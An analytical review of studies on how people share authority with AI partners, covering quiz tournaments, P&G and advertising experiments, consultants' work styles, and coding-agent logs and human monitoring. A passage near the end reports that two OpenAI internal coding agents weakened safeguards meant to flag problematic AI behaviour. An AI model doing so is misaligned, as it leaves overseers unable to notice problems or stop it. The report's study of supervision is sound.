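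Fast reactions explain only part of the agents' lead. In *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), agents had a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, comparable to human reaction times, and strong human players still won only 21% of games against them.

Participants also rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. However, the ban on talking affected only the humans, because the agents could not talk. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher quoted by PBS, points out that each agent only responds to what it observes in the game. In a separate test, Jaderberg and colleagues let two professional game testers talk freely while they played against a pair of agents. After six hours on one fixed map, the testers could win consistently by studying the agents' preferred routes and coordinating to avoid them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games.

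### The design of the quiz tournaments

In both of these games, partners could not propose moves to each other, override them or hand over control. People could do all three in the quiz tournaments of Gor and colleagues. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams and played 24 games, some in person and some online. Each team had up to three people and two AI agents.

Outside participants had built the 16 agents in an open competition. Most ran on models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and some combined several models. Their accuracy on the tournament questions ranged from 30% to 80%. The results therefore describe people working with agents that were often wrong, and today's models are much stronger.

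The teams chose their own AI partners. In the in-person tournament, they held a "serpentine" draft before each round. Teams picked in order from the lowest score to the highest, then in reverse, so the highest-scoring team picked twice in a row. No two teams could have the same agent in the same round. Online, the two opposing teams drafted before each game. The players knew the agents only by nicknames and had to judge them from earlier games.

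Teams judged the agents fairly well. In the in-person tournament, the agents that teams valued most in the draft tended to earn the most points, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The correlation in the online tournament was 0.57, which is not statistically significant because each tournament had only eight agents.

The quiz had two kinds of questions. A "tossup" is a series of clues that starts hard and gets easier, and any player, human or AI, can interrupt it by buzzing and answering at once. The team that answers correctly gets 10 points and a "bonus", which is three more questions, worth 10 points each, that its members can discuss.

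### Letting the AI answer alone

During a tossup, an AI teammate could buzz without anyone's approval. A wrong answer before the end of the question lost the team five points and barred all its members from trying again. The human players could stop the AI from buzzing by muting it at the start of the game or between questions, but they could not let it buzz again until the next game. The hand-and-brain chess players could reverse a change of role on their next move.

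One team asked to mute its agent immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a question that began with a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ. Once muted, the agent could no longer buzz, but it could still suggest answers to bonus questions.

Muting an AI helps when its human teammates would average more points on a question than it would. If the AI is right with probability q, each early buzz earns 10q − 5(1 − q) = 15q − 5 points on average, which is a gain whenever q is above one third. But if the humans would have averaged six points on the same question, the AI's buzz helps only when 15q − 5 is more than 6, which requires q to be above 73%. The AIs in the tournaments were right on 70.6% of their buzzes and the humans on 80%. An average AI could therefore help a weak team but hurt a strong one. The calculation leaves out the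 opponents and the bonus that follows a right answer.

To measure the effect of muting, Gor and colleagues estimated how many tossup points each team would have scored if it had left its AIs active throughout. Eight of the nine teams gained by muting. The ninth, a strong human team, muted too aggressively and lost points its AIs would have won. Together the teams captured 79% of the gain available to an oracle that knew every question and AI answer in advance. These are estimates, because nobody can know whether a person would have answered a question on which the AI had already buzzed wrongly. They also compare muting with leaving the AI on, so they do not show that a team gained by letting the AI buzz at all.

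Only 9% of mutings came at the best moment. 73% came too late, and 18% came too early, by an average of 9.8 questions in a game of 20. Gor and colleagues conclude that over-reliance was more common in tossups but under-reliance was more severe.

Teams that muted an AI late did not necessarily judge badly, because a team without the oracle's foresight will usually mute later than the oracle does. If an AI will answer questions 6 and 9 wrongly, the oracle mutes it before question 6. A team learning from this game has no reason to mute it until after that question, and may sensibly wait for a second mistake because muting lasts for the rest of the game. The early mutings seem a more serious problem, since some teams gave up half a game of useful answers, apparently because of a few early mistakes.

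The paper also reports that mutings came 3.4 questions too early on average, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. If 18% of mutings were 9.8 questions early, they would make the average only 1.8 questions early, and the late mutings would reduce that figure.

Teams muted the AIs more often on topics where the AIs struggled, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let them answer on literature and military history. An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it.

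### Choosing between two AI answers

On bonus questions, the humans first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw an answer from each AI, with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave the team's final answer. For one question, the team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The humans said nitrogen. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence after an arithmetic mistake, and the other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The team kept nitrogen, which was correct.

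| Who answered | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Humans before seeing the AI answers | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two AIs, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI on each question, chosen with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams clearly did better than the humans alone or a typical AI alone. Their lead over the best AI was much smaller, if it existed at all, because that AI was right about 80% of the time. The question writers had also looked for questions that exploited each side's weaknesses, which gave the partners more chances to correct each other than ordinary questions might.

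The 81.7% is also somewhat doubtful, because the other figures imply a total of about 79%. Humans began right on 42.8% of questions and kept 98.0% of those answers. On another 38.4%, only an AI began right, and the teams adopted 94.4% of those answers. When everyone began wrong, the teams still got 5.5% of the questions right. A total of 79% would be only slightly above the 77.6% for the better AI.

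The humans contributed more by choosing between the AIs' answers than by knowing the answers themselves. They were right when both AIs were wrong on only 3.6% of questions. Exactly one of the two AIs was right on about 36%, and choosing at random would have got about half of those wrong. The players did the same job as the manager in the chess simulation, and they often recognised a right answer they had not been able to produce.

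An author who had played in quiz tournaments watched the recordings and noted how the players chose when they revised an answer. In about 55% of the cases where they had a real choice and somebody had the right answer, they followed two AIs that agreed. In about a third, they relied on their own knowledge and were right more than 90% of the time. They seldom went by the confidence scores, and in the about 11 cases where they did, they were right only slightly more than half the time.

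Explanations had a mixed effect. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated the wording of the question, though neither was a good sign that the answer was right. Explanations that cited specific clues were a better guide, and players responded to them. In one game, the humans and an AI with 95% confidence all had the wrong answer, but a player trusted the other AI's citation more, and the team switched to the right answer.

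Humans had formal authority over every final answer, but their effective authority was smaller. On the 50.7% of questions where they had no answer or were not confident, they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. An AI therefore supplied the answer to nearly half of all questions, and on those the humans at most decided which AI to follow. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AIs' answers, but the AIs did not determine all the rest, since the humans had often given the same answer first.

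### When a second AI confirms a mistake

Teams that began wrong missed a correct AI answer 3.9% of the time. Teams that began right let an AI mislead them 1.7% of the time. The 3.9% appears to include questions where no AI was right, because teams failed to adopt 5.6% of the correct answers the AIs did offer. In absolute terms, the humans missed about 39 chances and gave up about 11 right answers. (The detailed breakdown covers 1,664 answers, more than the 1,440 reported for the tournaments, so these counts are approximate.)

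Half of the missed chances came from a rare situation in which one AI repeated the humans' wrong answer while the other had the right one. This happened only 31 times, but the humans kept their wrong answer in 20 of them, or 64.5%. They were also more likely to keep a wrong answer when they were confident. The number of missed chances in each situation follows from the percentages that Gor and colleagues report:

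| Humans' wrong first answer | One AI repeated it | No AI repeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 17 of 21 (81.0%) | 13 of 157 (8.3%) |
| Unsure | 3 of 10 (30.0%) | 6 of 810 (0.7%) |

Gor and colleagues attribute the 64.5% to confirmation bias, the tendency to overweight evidence that supports what one already believes. The numbers also fit a more charitable explanation, because it would have been a good rule for the humans to always keep their first answer when one AI supported it and the other opposed it. In such cases, the humans' first answer was right at least 183 times, and the dissenting AI was right 31 times.

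The teams did slightly better than that rule. They abandoned 11 of the 31 wrong answers and only about three of the right ones. It seems reasonable to trust an answer that a second source has confirmed, and the 64.5% counts only the cases where that answer was wrong. A team with only the AI that had the right answer might have avoided some of these mistakes, but it would have lost the benefit of agreement on other questions. Teams missed a correct answer only 0.7% of the time when both AIs agreed, and 6.2% when they differed.

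The about 11 answers on which an AI misled the humans also came when the two AIs disagreed. The paper's main text gives a rate above 10% for both AIs agreeing on a wrong answer, but its detailed figures show no such error in 421 cases where they agreed.

### Whether the roles were settling

The teams seemed to improve with practice. Their error rate on bonus questions fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. When the two AIs disagreed, players also became better at picking the right one, with their success rate rising from 27.1% to 75.0%. These figures presumably cover only the hardest questions, since the average across the tournaments was 83.3%. Players would not have improved at choosing between the AIs if they had just followed them whenever they were unsure.

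Some of the improvement may have other causes. Each round had its own theme, so the questions changed. The later rounds were knockout games, and by then the weaker teams had left. The organisers also changed the draft for those rounds to give teams a better chance of getting the AIs they wanted. Teams could also have learned which agents to avoid and drafted better ones. That would be real learning, but it would not show that they had become better at judging a particular answer.

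Roles showed little sign of settling in the tossups. The share of teams that muted an AI ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the theme of the round, and teams chose their agents again at the start of every game. A team could use what it had learned about an agent only if it managed to draft that agent again.

In the bonus rounds, the humans made every final decision, but over time they adopted more of the correct answers the AIs offered, so more of the team's answers came from the AIs. Each session lasted only about two hours, and Gor and colleagues acknowledge that with longer experience players might judge their AIs better or start to trust them too much.

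## Office work: people with AI against teams of people

The quiz organisers could score people, AI agents and mixed teams on the same questions because every question had a right answer. Most office work has no right answer, and people often do it with colleagues. Researchers studying AI in offices have therefore asked whether one person with an AI system can do the work of two people. The answer matters to employers, but it doesn't show whether the person adds anything to the AI.

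### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Procter & Gamble, a large consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. In a one-day online workshop, 791 employees worked on real problems from their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. They could propose new products, packaging, advertising or ways of selling in shops. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side, as the company's own early-stage teams do, but most partners did not know each other.

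People in the AI groups had an hour of training with the tool. Each person or pair then wrote five ideas, picked one and developed it into a full proposal. Experts rated the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced. The table gives the average ratings relative to people working alone without AI, in standard deviations of that group's scores.

| Who worked on the proposal | Proposals | Quality | Rated in the top 10% |
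|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI matched two people without it. The estimate for the person with AI is 0.13 standard deviations higher, and the reported standard errors imply a 95% range from about 0.09 lower to 0.35 higher. The pairs could therefore have been better, but not by much.

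An earlier version of the paper also reported that people working alone with AI spent 16.4% less time on the task than people working alone without it, and that pairs with AI spent 12.7% less. The main text of the journal article leaves out these times but reports that AI made the proposals much longer. A person with AI wrote about 890 words, compared with 380 for a person without it.

The raters may have been impressed by the length of the proposals written with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found no link between length and quality among proposals written without AI, but those were on average less than half as long as the ones written with it. The five short ideas people wrote at the start were also better with AI, which is a better reason to think that AI improved the content.

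### Whether the AI replaced a colleague

AI clearly helped people who worked alone, with a gain of 0.37 standard deviations. The gain for pairs was smaller, about 0.15, and not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Dell'Acqua and colleagues interpret the 0.15 as help that anyone can get from AI, with or without a colleague. They attribute the other 0.22 of the individuals' gain, about 60% of it, to the AI doing some of what a colleague would otherwise do. They call this split indicative, and it is very uncertain. The 0.22 difference has a margin of error of about 0.32, so AI may have helped pairs just as much as individuals.

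The content of the proposals gives the idea some support. Without AI, researchers working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared, as one would expect if the AI supplied some of the missing colleague's knowledge. Employees who did not regularly develop products also benefited, scoring 0.32 standard deviations higher when working alone with AI than similar employees without it.

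A second person added almost nothing to the average quality of work done with AI, but may have made an outstanding proposal more likely. Pairs with AI produced about 19 of the proposals in the top tenth, and individuals with AI produced about 12, although more individuals than pairs worked with AI. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061), and pairs with AI were not significantly ahead of pairs without it either. A company that needs only a few excellent ideas might still want to keep the second person.

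### Better ideas, weaker choices

In this experiment, the AI could propose ideas, but people decided which idea to develop and what to submit. In each pair, the researchers picked one member at random to share a screen and submit the proposal.

AI improved the proposals mainly by giving people better ideas to choose from, but it did not help them pick the best one. People with AI picked the best of their five ideas only about 37% of the time, compared with about half the time for pairs without AI. Picking at random would have succeeded 20% of the time.

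Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI tools tend to agree with their users, whereas a colleague would object to a weak idea. People may also understand an idea less well if they did not think of it themselves. The experiment did not test either explanation. It is also unclear whether people asked the AI which idea to pick, so the weaker choices may reflect bad advice from the AI, or working with AI may have made people's own judgement worse.

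The final texts also don't show who had effective authority. The researchers measured how many sentences in each proposal came almost word for word from the AI. Many people took more than three quarters of their text from the AI, while some took none. But a person could spend an hour telling the AI what to write and then copy all of it, or take the whole idea from the AI and write it up in their own words.

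People with AI were also less confident. They were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect their proposals to rank in the top 10%, even though their proposals were better on average. They may have found it hard to judge work that was only partly their own, or assumed that everyone else had the same help.

### Advertisements with a human or an AI partner

The workshop compared one person with AI to two people. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) instead gave everyone a partner, either another person or an AI agent. According to the October 2026 revision of their paper, 2,234 people in the United States took part. Of these, 1,258 worked with an agent built on GPT-4o and 976 with another person. They had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report.

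Both partners worked on the same screen and could send each other messages. The agent could write and edit text, choose a stock photograph or generate a new image, much as a human partner could, but it could not submit an advertisement. The researchers did not reveal which partners were human until the end. Of the people who worked with the agent, 94.5% recognised it as an AI, while only 57.4% of those with a human partner were sure enough to say their partner was human.

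People with an AI partner submitted 50% more advertisements per person than people with a human partner. The totals imply about 5.8 for each person with an AI and 3.8 for each person with a human partner, so two people together made about 7.7, roughly a third more than one person with an AI. Giving two people an AI each would therefore produce more advertisements than having them work together, but replacing one member of a pair with this agent would reduce the pair's output.

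Some of the difference per person may come from the submission rules. Both members of a human pair had to confirm each advertisement, whereas someone with an AI partner apparently needed nobody's agreement. The experiment also had no group of people working alone. Someone in such a group might have made more than 3.8 advertisements, perhaps as many as a person with the AI.

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the advertisements on a seven-point scale. Human-AI teams scored 0.32 points higher than human pairs for text and 0.14 lower for images, and there was no clear difference in how likely raters said they were to click. The texts from human-AI teams were also more alike. Ju and Aral suggest that the agent wrote well but was poor at judging which picture would appeal to people, while two people could discuss the picture until they agreed. They expect AI systems to get better at this,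 so the human pairs' lead on images may not last.

### From editing to giving instructions

People with an AI partner wrote less of the advertisement themselves and spent more effort telling the partner what to do. They made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs. The share of messages about the task was also 24% higher, while human pairs sent a larger share of social and emotional messages, such as apologies for a delay.

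The AI wrote about 58% of the text, compared with an average of 50% for a human partner. The 58% figure may be too high, because the researchers counted any sudden addition of more than ten characters as the AI's work, and people can also paste in text.

These roles formed early in the session, and the differences from human pairs lasted to the end, though there were smaller shifts along the way. When people praised the AI's work, its share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points within a few minutes, but praise for a human partner had no significant effect. Ju and Aral think people discovered what the AI could do and then gave it more to write. That is plausible, but people may have praised one draft while asking for the next, in which case the praise would not have caused the change.

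People who left more of the text to the AI got better ratings for the text but submitted fewer advertisements, perhaps because they were less engaged. Those who kept their messages to the task made more and better advertisements. The abstract presents these messages as a cause of the better results, but the researchers randomly assigned only the partner, not how people worked with it. People who were better at the task may also have given clearer instructions, and the paper's discussion of its limits doesn't rule this out.

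### The advertisements in use

In early 2025, Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X. Users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. Advertisements by human-AI teams and human pairs did not differ significantly in click rate, cost per click or the time people then spent reading the report.

Advertisements with better-rated text attracted more clicks, about 3.5% more for each point on the scale. Working with an AI raised the text rating by about a third of a point, so the researchers calculate that it increased clicks by about 1% through better text. This assumes that the better text caused the extra clicks. Overall, human-AI teams got about 1% fewer clicks than teams of people, but the margin of error was about 5% in either direction, too wide to detect a gain that small. For the think tank, it hardly mattered who made the advertisements, except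 that a person with AI made more of them.

Neither the agent experiment nor the Procter & Gamble study tested AI alone, although the agent could already do everything except submit. Adding an AI-alone group would have been fairly easy in both, since the raters did not know who had made the work. Human-AI teams have tended to do better in creative tasks than in decisions, so synergy is possible here, but neither experiment can show it.

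### Three ways of sharing one task

In both experiments, the researchers compared groups with different partners. Another approach is to give everyone the same AI and see how they divide the work with it. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes such a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants could use GPT-4 as they liked, and the researchers recorded nearly 5,000 of their exchanges with it.

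Walsh explains in *3 ways to use AI* that each consultant had to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands deserved investment. They received interview notes and business data and wrote a memo to the chief executive. The researchers scored each memo on whether it recommended the right brand and how persuasive it was.

The researchers sorted the consultants into three groups by who chose what needed doing and who worked out how to do it. They called one group "centaurs", a narrower use of the word than in chess, where it means any team of a human and a chess engine.

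| Group | Share of consultants | Who decided what to do | Who decided how | Skills gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Person | Largely the AI | Working with AI |
| Centaurs | 14% | Person | Person | Knowledge of the subject |
| Self-automators | 27% | AI | AI | Neither |

Cyborgs used the AI at every stage, asking for analyses, challenging its answers and adding data. Centaurs asked for help with specific parts. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a centaur who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators put all the material into one or two prompts, and 44% of them, or about 12% of all the consultants, submitted the AI's answer unchanged. Nobody let the AI decide what to do while keeping control of how to do it.

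All the consultants had the final say over their memo. They could also choose which decisions to leave to the AI, because the researchers gave them no instructions about how to use it. Self-automators handed most decisions to the AI at the start. Cyborgs could take a decision back at any point, but the AI still influenced many of their choices.

### Accuracy and the persuasiveness of the AI

Centaurs were the most accurate. Their memos were about as persuasive as the cyborgs', while the self-automators' memos were less persuasive. The article by Candelon and colleagues gives this ranking but not the size of the differences, and only about 34 people were centaurs.

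The ranking also doesn't show that working like a centaur makes people more accurate. The consultants chose how to work, and those who already knew how to solve the problem had less reason to leave the analysis to the AI. To find out whether working this way helps, researchers would have to assign consultants to it at random, for example by letting some ask the AI only about methods and requiring others to start from a complete AI draft.

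Close involvement did not protect the cyborgs from mistakes, plausibly because some asked the AI to check its own work and accepted a confident justification of a wrong answer. MIT Sloan describes a study of consultants at the same firm in which challenging a recommendation made the AI defend it more insistently, even when it was wrong. A consultant who challenges the AI this way is using their formal authority, but consults only the source they doubt. Centaurs who did the calculation themselves had an independent result to compare with the AI's answer.

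The centaurs' greater accuracy than the self-automators does not establish that they would beat the AI alone. Self-automators who submitted the AI's answer unchanged come close to an AI-alone group, but they still chose the prompt, and a careless prompt could make the AI look worse than it was. A proper AI-alone test would give the model the full material many times with a carefully written prompt and count how often it picked the right brand.

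The findings on skills are less certain. The published accounts describe recorded exchanges and follow-up interviews, but no test of what the consultants could do afterwards without AI. The accounts also differ slightly on the cyborgs. Candelon and colleagues report that they kept up their knowledge of the subject, while Walsh reports that they gained little. People plausibly learn little from a task they hand over completely, but a single task is too short to show that anyone's expertise has declined.

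### Partnerships that last longer than a day

None of these partnerships outlasted the experiment. The advertising teams worked together for 40 minutes, the Procter & Gamble teams for part of a day, and the consultants on a single task. There is little evidence about office teams that work together for weeks or months. In their October 2026 revision, Ju and Aral still describe the effects of repeated collaboration as unexplored, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues leave the effects of longer use to future research.

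The lead that people with AI had over human pairs could grow or shrink with time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that their results may understate the benefits of AI because the participants had little experience with prompting. But most of the human pairs had never worked together, and colleagues who know each other's strengths might have done better than strangers on a video call.

People may also use AI differently once it is routine. At Procter & Gamble, people with AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm and energy during the task than people working alone without it. Those who came to expect to use AI more in their future work also tended to report a larger rise. The researchers think good first experiences could lead people to keep using AI, but some of the enthusiasm may have come from trying something new. The consultants knew that researchers were watching them. Hila Lifshitz,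 one of the researchers, tells Walsh that handing whole tasks to AI is much more common in many organisations.

A company may not notice if its staff start to hand over more of their work to AI. Candelon and colleagues point out that a self-automator who accepts the first draft and a cyborg who accepts a draft after many revisions can look identical in acceptance-rate data.

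## Software development: who plans and who executes

Acceptance rates reveal little about how people share work with an AI system, but software developers' session logs record it in much more detail. Many developers now use a coding agent, an AI system that can edit files and run commands as well as write text, and the log of a session contains every instruction and action. The largest studies of these logs come from Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, and OpenAI, which makes Codex. Both companies are studying their own products and benefit if their agents appear useful and under human control, and outside researchers generally cannot read the sessions to check the results.

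### How a session works

The user and the agent take turns. The user types a request, for example to fix a broken login page. The agent then takes a series of actions, such as finding the relevant files, editing the code and running tests. It stops when it has finished, when it needs an answer or when the user interrupts it. The user then types the next request.

According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a person sends about four messages in a typical session. Each message sets off around ten actions by the agent on average, so a session may involve some 40 actions. Anthropic also found that about 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per message, and about one in 2,300 averaged more than 500.

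By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action before taking it. Approving a proposed action is adoption. Users can also turn on auto-approval, a form of delegation that lets the agent act without asking. In both cases, the user can interrupt the agent at any time and so keeps formal authority over the whole session.

### Planning and execution

The June 2026 study covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, analyze the transcripts instead of reading them themselves. The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning or execution, and attributed it to the user or the agent. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions include which files to change,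 what code to write and which commands to run.

On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it.

The shares count all decisions equally, regardless of importance. In a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, a user with these average shares would make 7 planning decisions and 8 execution decisions, or 30% of the total, and might still have made every decision that mattered to them. But some execution decisions have lasting effects. For example, Anthropic counts the choice of programming language as execution, although a team may have to use that language for years.

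A decision is also hard to credit to one partner when the agent proposes the options and the user chooses. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the most common reason Claude Code stopped by itself was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of such stops). A user who picks one of three suggested approaches has made a planning decision, but the agent had already narrowed the choice to those three. The 70% may therefore overstate how much of the planning began with the user.

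Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on "the majority of sessions", which could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. It also compared some classifications with automatic records and found that more than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This comparison helps verify what kind of work people were doing, but not who made the decisions.

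Random mistakes in attribution would not explain the contrast between 70% and 20%, because they pull both figures towards 50%. If the model credited the wrong partner in one decision out of ten, the true shares would be about 75% and 12.5%. A consistent bias would be more serious. The model might credit users with plans they had only approved, or overlook decisions they had made before the session began.

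The two shares are averages over seven months in which the work changed. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. The estimated value of the average task, based on what freelancers charge for similar work, rose by 27%. The averages therefore don't show whether people kept the same share of planning as they gave the agent different and more valuable work.

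The agent took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Even users who made nearly all the execution decisions did not have to guide each step, since they could decide several in advance by naming the file to change and the test to run.

### What the user's expertise adds

Anthropic's model also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to check, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. A high rating did not require coding skill. An accountant who had never used the programming language Python would count as an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules a Python script had to enforce.

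An expert's request typically set off 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about five actions and 600 words for a novice's. Part of this difference arises because experts and novices do different kinds of work. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up the expertise scale. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

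So the people best able to judge the agent's work also gave it more to do at a time. They may still have kept control, because someone who writes a precise request decides in advance what the agent would otherwise have to ask about or guess.

Experts also had better results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was solid evidence of it, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. After adjustment for the type of task, novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate of verified success was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

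This is some evidence that the person affects the result, because if the agent alone determined the outcome, similar tasks should succeed about equally often. But the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a user whose session is going badly may look less expert. For example, a user the agent often corrects would get a lower expertise rating, even if the problem was that the task was unfamiliar to both of them.

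The study also compares teams only with other teams, so it cannot establish synergy. An AI-alone condition is hard to define here because somebody has to tell the agent what to build. One could give the agent only the user's first request and compare its output with the result of the full session to see what the user's later messages added.

Anthropic suggests watching whether expertise becomes less valuable over time, because a decline may mean that models are starting to supply judgement that now comes from users. The company already tracks a related gap between occupations. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Both groups improved over the seven months as agents got better, but the gap stayed about the same.

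### From approving steps to monitoring

Anthropic's February study of Claude Code found that more experienced users auto-approve the agent's actions more often but also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%.

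Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. People who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Once they let the agent run on its own, they have to watch what it does and stop it when something goes wrong.

If auto-approval rose from 20% to 40% of turns and nothing else changed, interruptions would rise from 5% to 9% only if users interrupted 21% of auto-approved turns and 1% of the others. Such a large difference is possible. If the real difference is smaller, something else must have contributed to the rise. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

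Only some interruptions were corrections. About 32% corrected the agent or supplied missing technical context. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user had already received enough help. If these proportions hold for experienced users, they corrected the agent or gave it missing information in only about 3% of turns. The higher interruption rate is evidence that people were still paying attention, but not that their supervision was effective, because the study did not measure how many mistakes they should have caught.

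The default settings also make it harder to infer growing trust from a switch to auto-approval. Every new user starts with manual approval, and some may have wanted auto-approval from the beginning but taken a while to turn it on.

Selection could also produce part of the trend. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If all 20 complete 750 sessions but only 30 of the others do, auto-approval rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged nearly five a day. Such heavy users probably differed from most newcomers from the start. Comparing their early sessions with their later ones would show how much they had changed.

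Among Anthropic's employees, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures track one organisation over time and include improvements in the models, so they do not contradict the rise in interruptions with experience. They suggest that people had less reason to intervene as the agent improved.

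Like the AI in the maze experiment, the agent also partly determines when people get to decide. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users who rely on these questions need the agent to recognise when it is unsure, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments.

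Monitoring becomes harder when one person runs several agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. Under Aghion and Tirole's model, this overload should reduce those users' effective authority. Approving every action by hand would not solve the problem, because a chain of 100 actions would require 100 approvals and the user might soon stop reading the requests.

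Based on its study, Anthropic advises against rules that would require people to approve every action, arguing that these would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has an interest in avoiding such rules. Its data support the narrower point that many experienced users prefer another way of supervising, but do not compare how much harm each kind of supervision fails to prevent.

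### Tasks that agents complete unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's own researchers used coding agents. A program estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. Over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

This implies that people and agents together completed more than twice as many of these tasks as the agents completed without intervention. Of the results in these studies, this comes closest to showing that a team outperforms the AI alone. The real advantage may be smaller, because agents might have finished some of the tasks without the researcher's help. To measure it, OpenAI would have to let agents continue unaided in a random sample of cases where a researcher wanted to intervene.

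A second report followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how many tasks agents completed without human intervention:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The remaining tasks include both failures and successes with human help, so the table does not show how often researchers and agents succeeded together. But unless the mix of tasks had changed, tasks of a given length required human help less often in October than in March.

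The mix of work may well have changed. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have assigned different work to the agents, and success depended heavily on the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. With only these two types of task, increasing the share of monitoring from 30% to 50% would raise the overall success rate from 41% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

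People have also been giving agents longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. An agent may therefore need less help with last year's tasks but still need plenty with the ones people give it now. Whether the human contribution is shrinking depends on whether it is measured on a fixed set of tasks or on people's current work.

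OpenAI also reports a division between planning and execution in its own work, where people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced. This is weak evidence about who has authority, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while its code takes thousands of lines.

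The agents' work can also affect how people supervise them. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A person who relies on such safeguards still has the authority to stop an agent but may not learn that there is a reason to.

### Code review as the bottleneck

In most software teams, a developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the product. The reviewer can ask for corrections or refuse the change, so a person can override an agent even if nobody watched it write the code.

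He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happened to this power at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, so the study is more independent than those by Anthropic and OpenAI.

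The company reached its goal after ten months. By then, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only to 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

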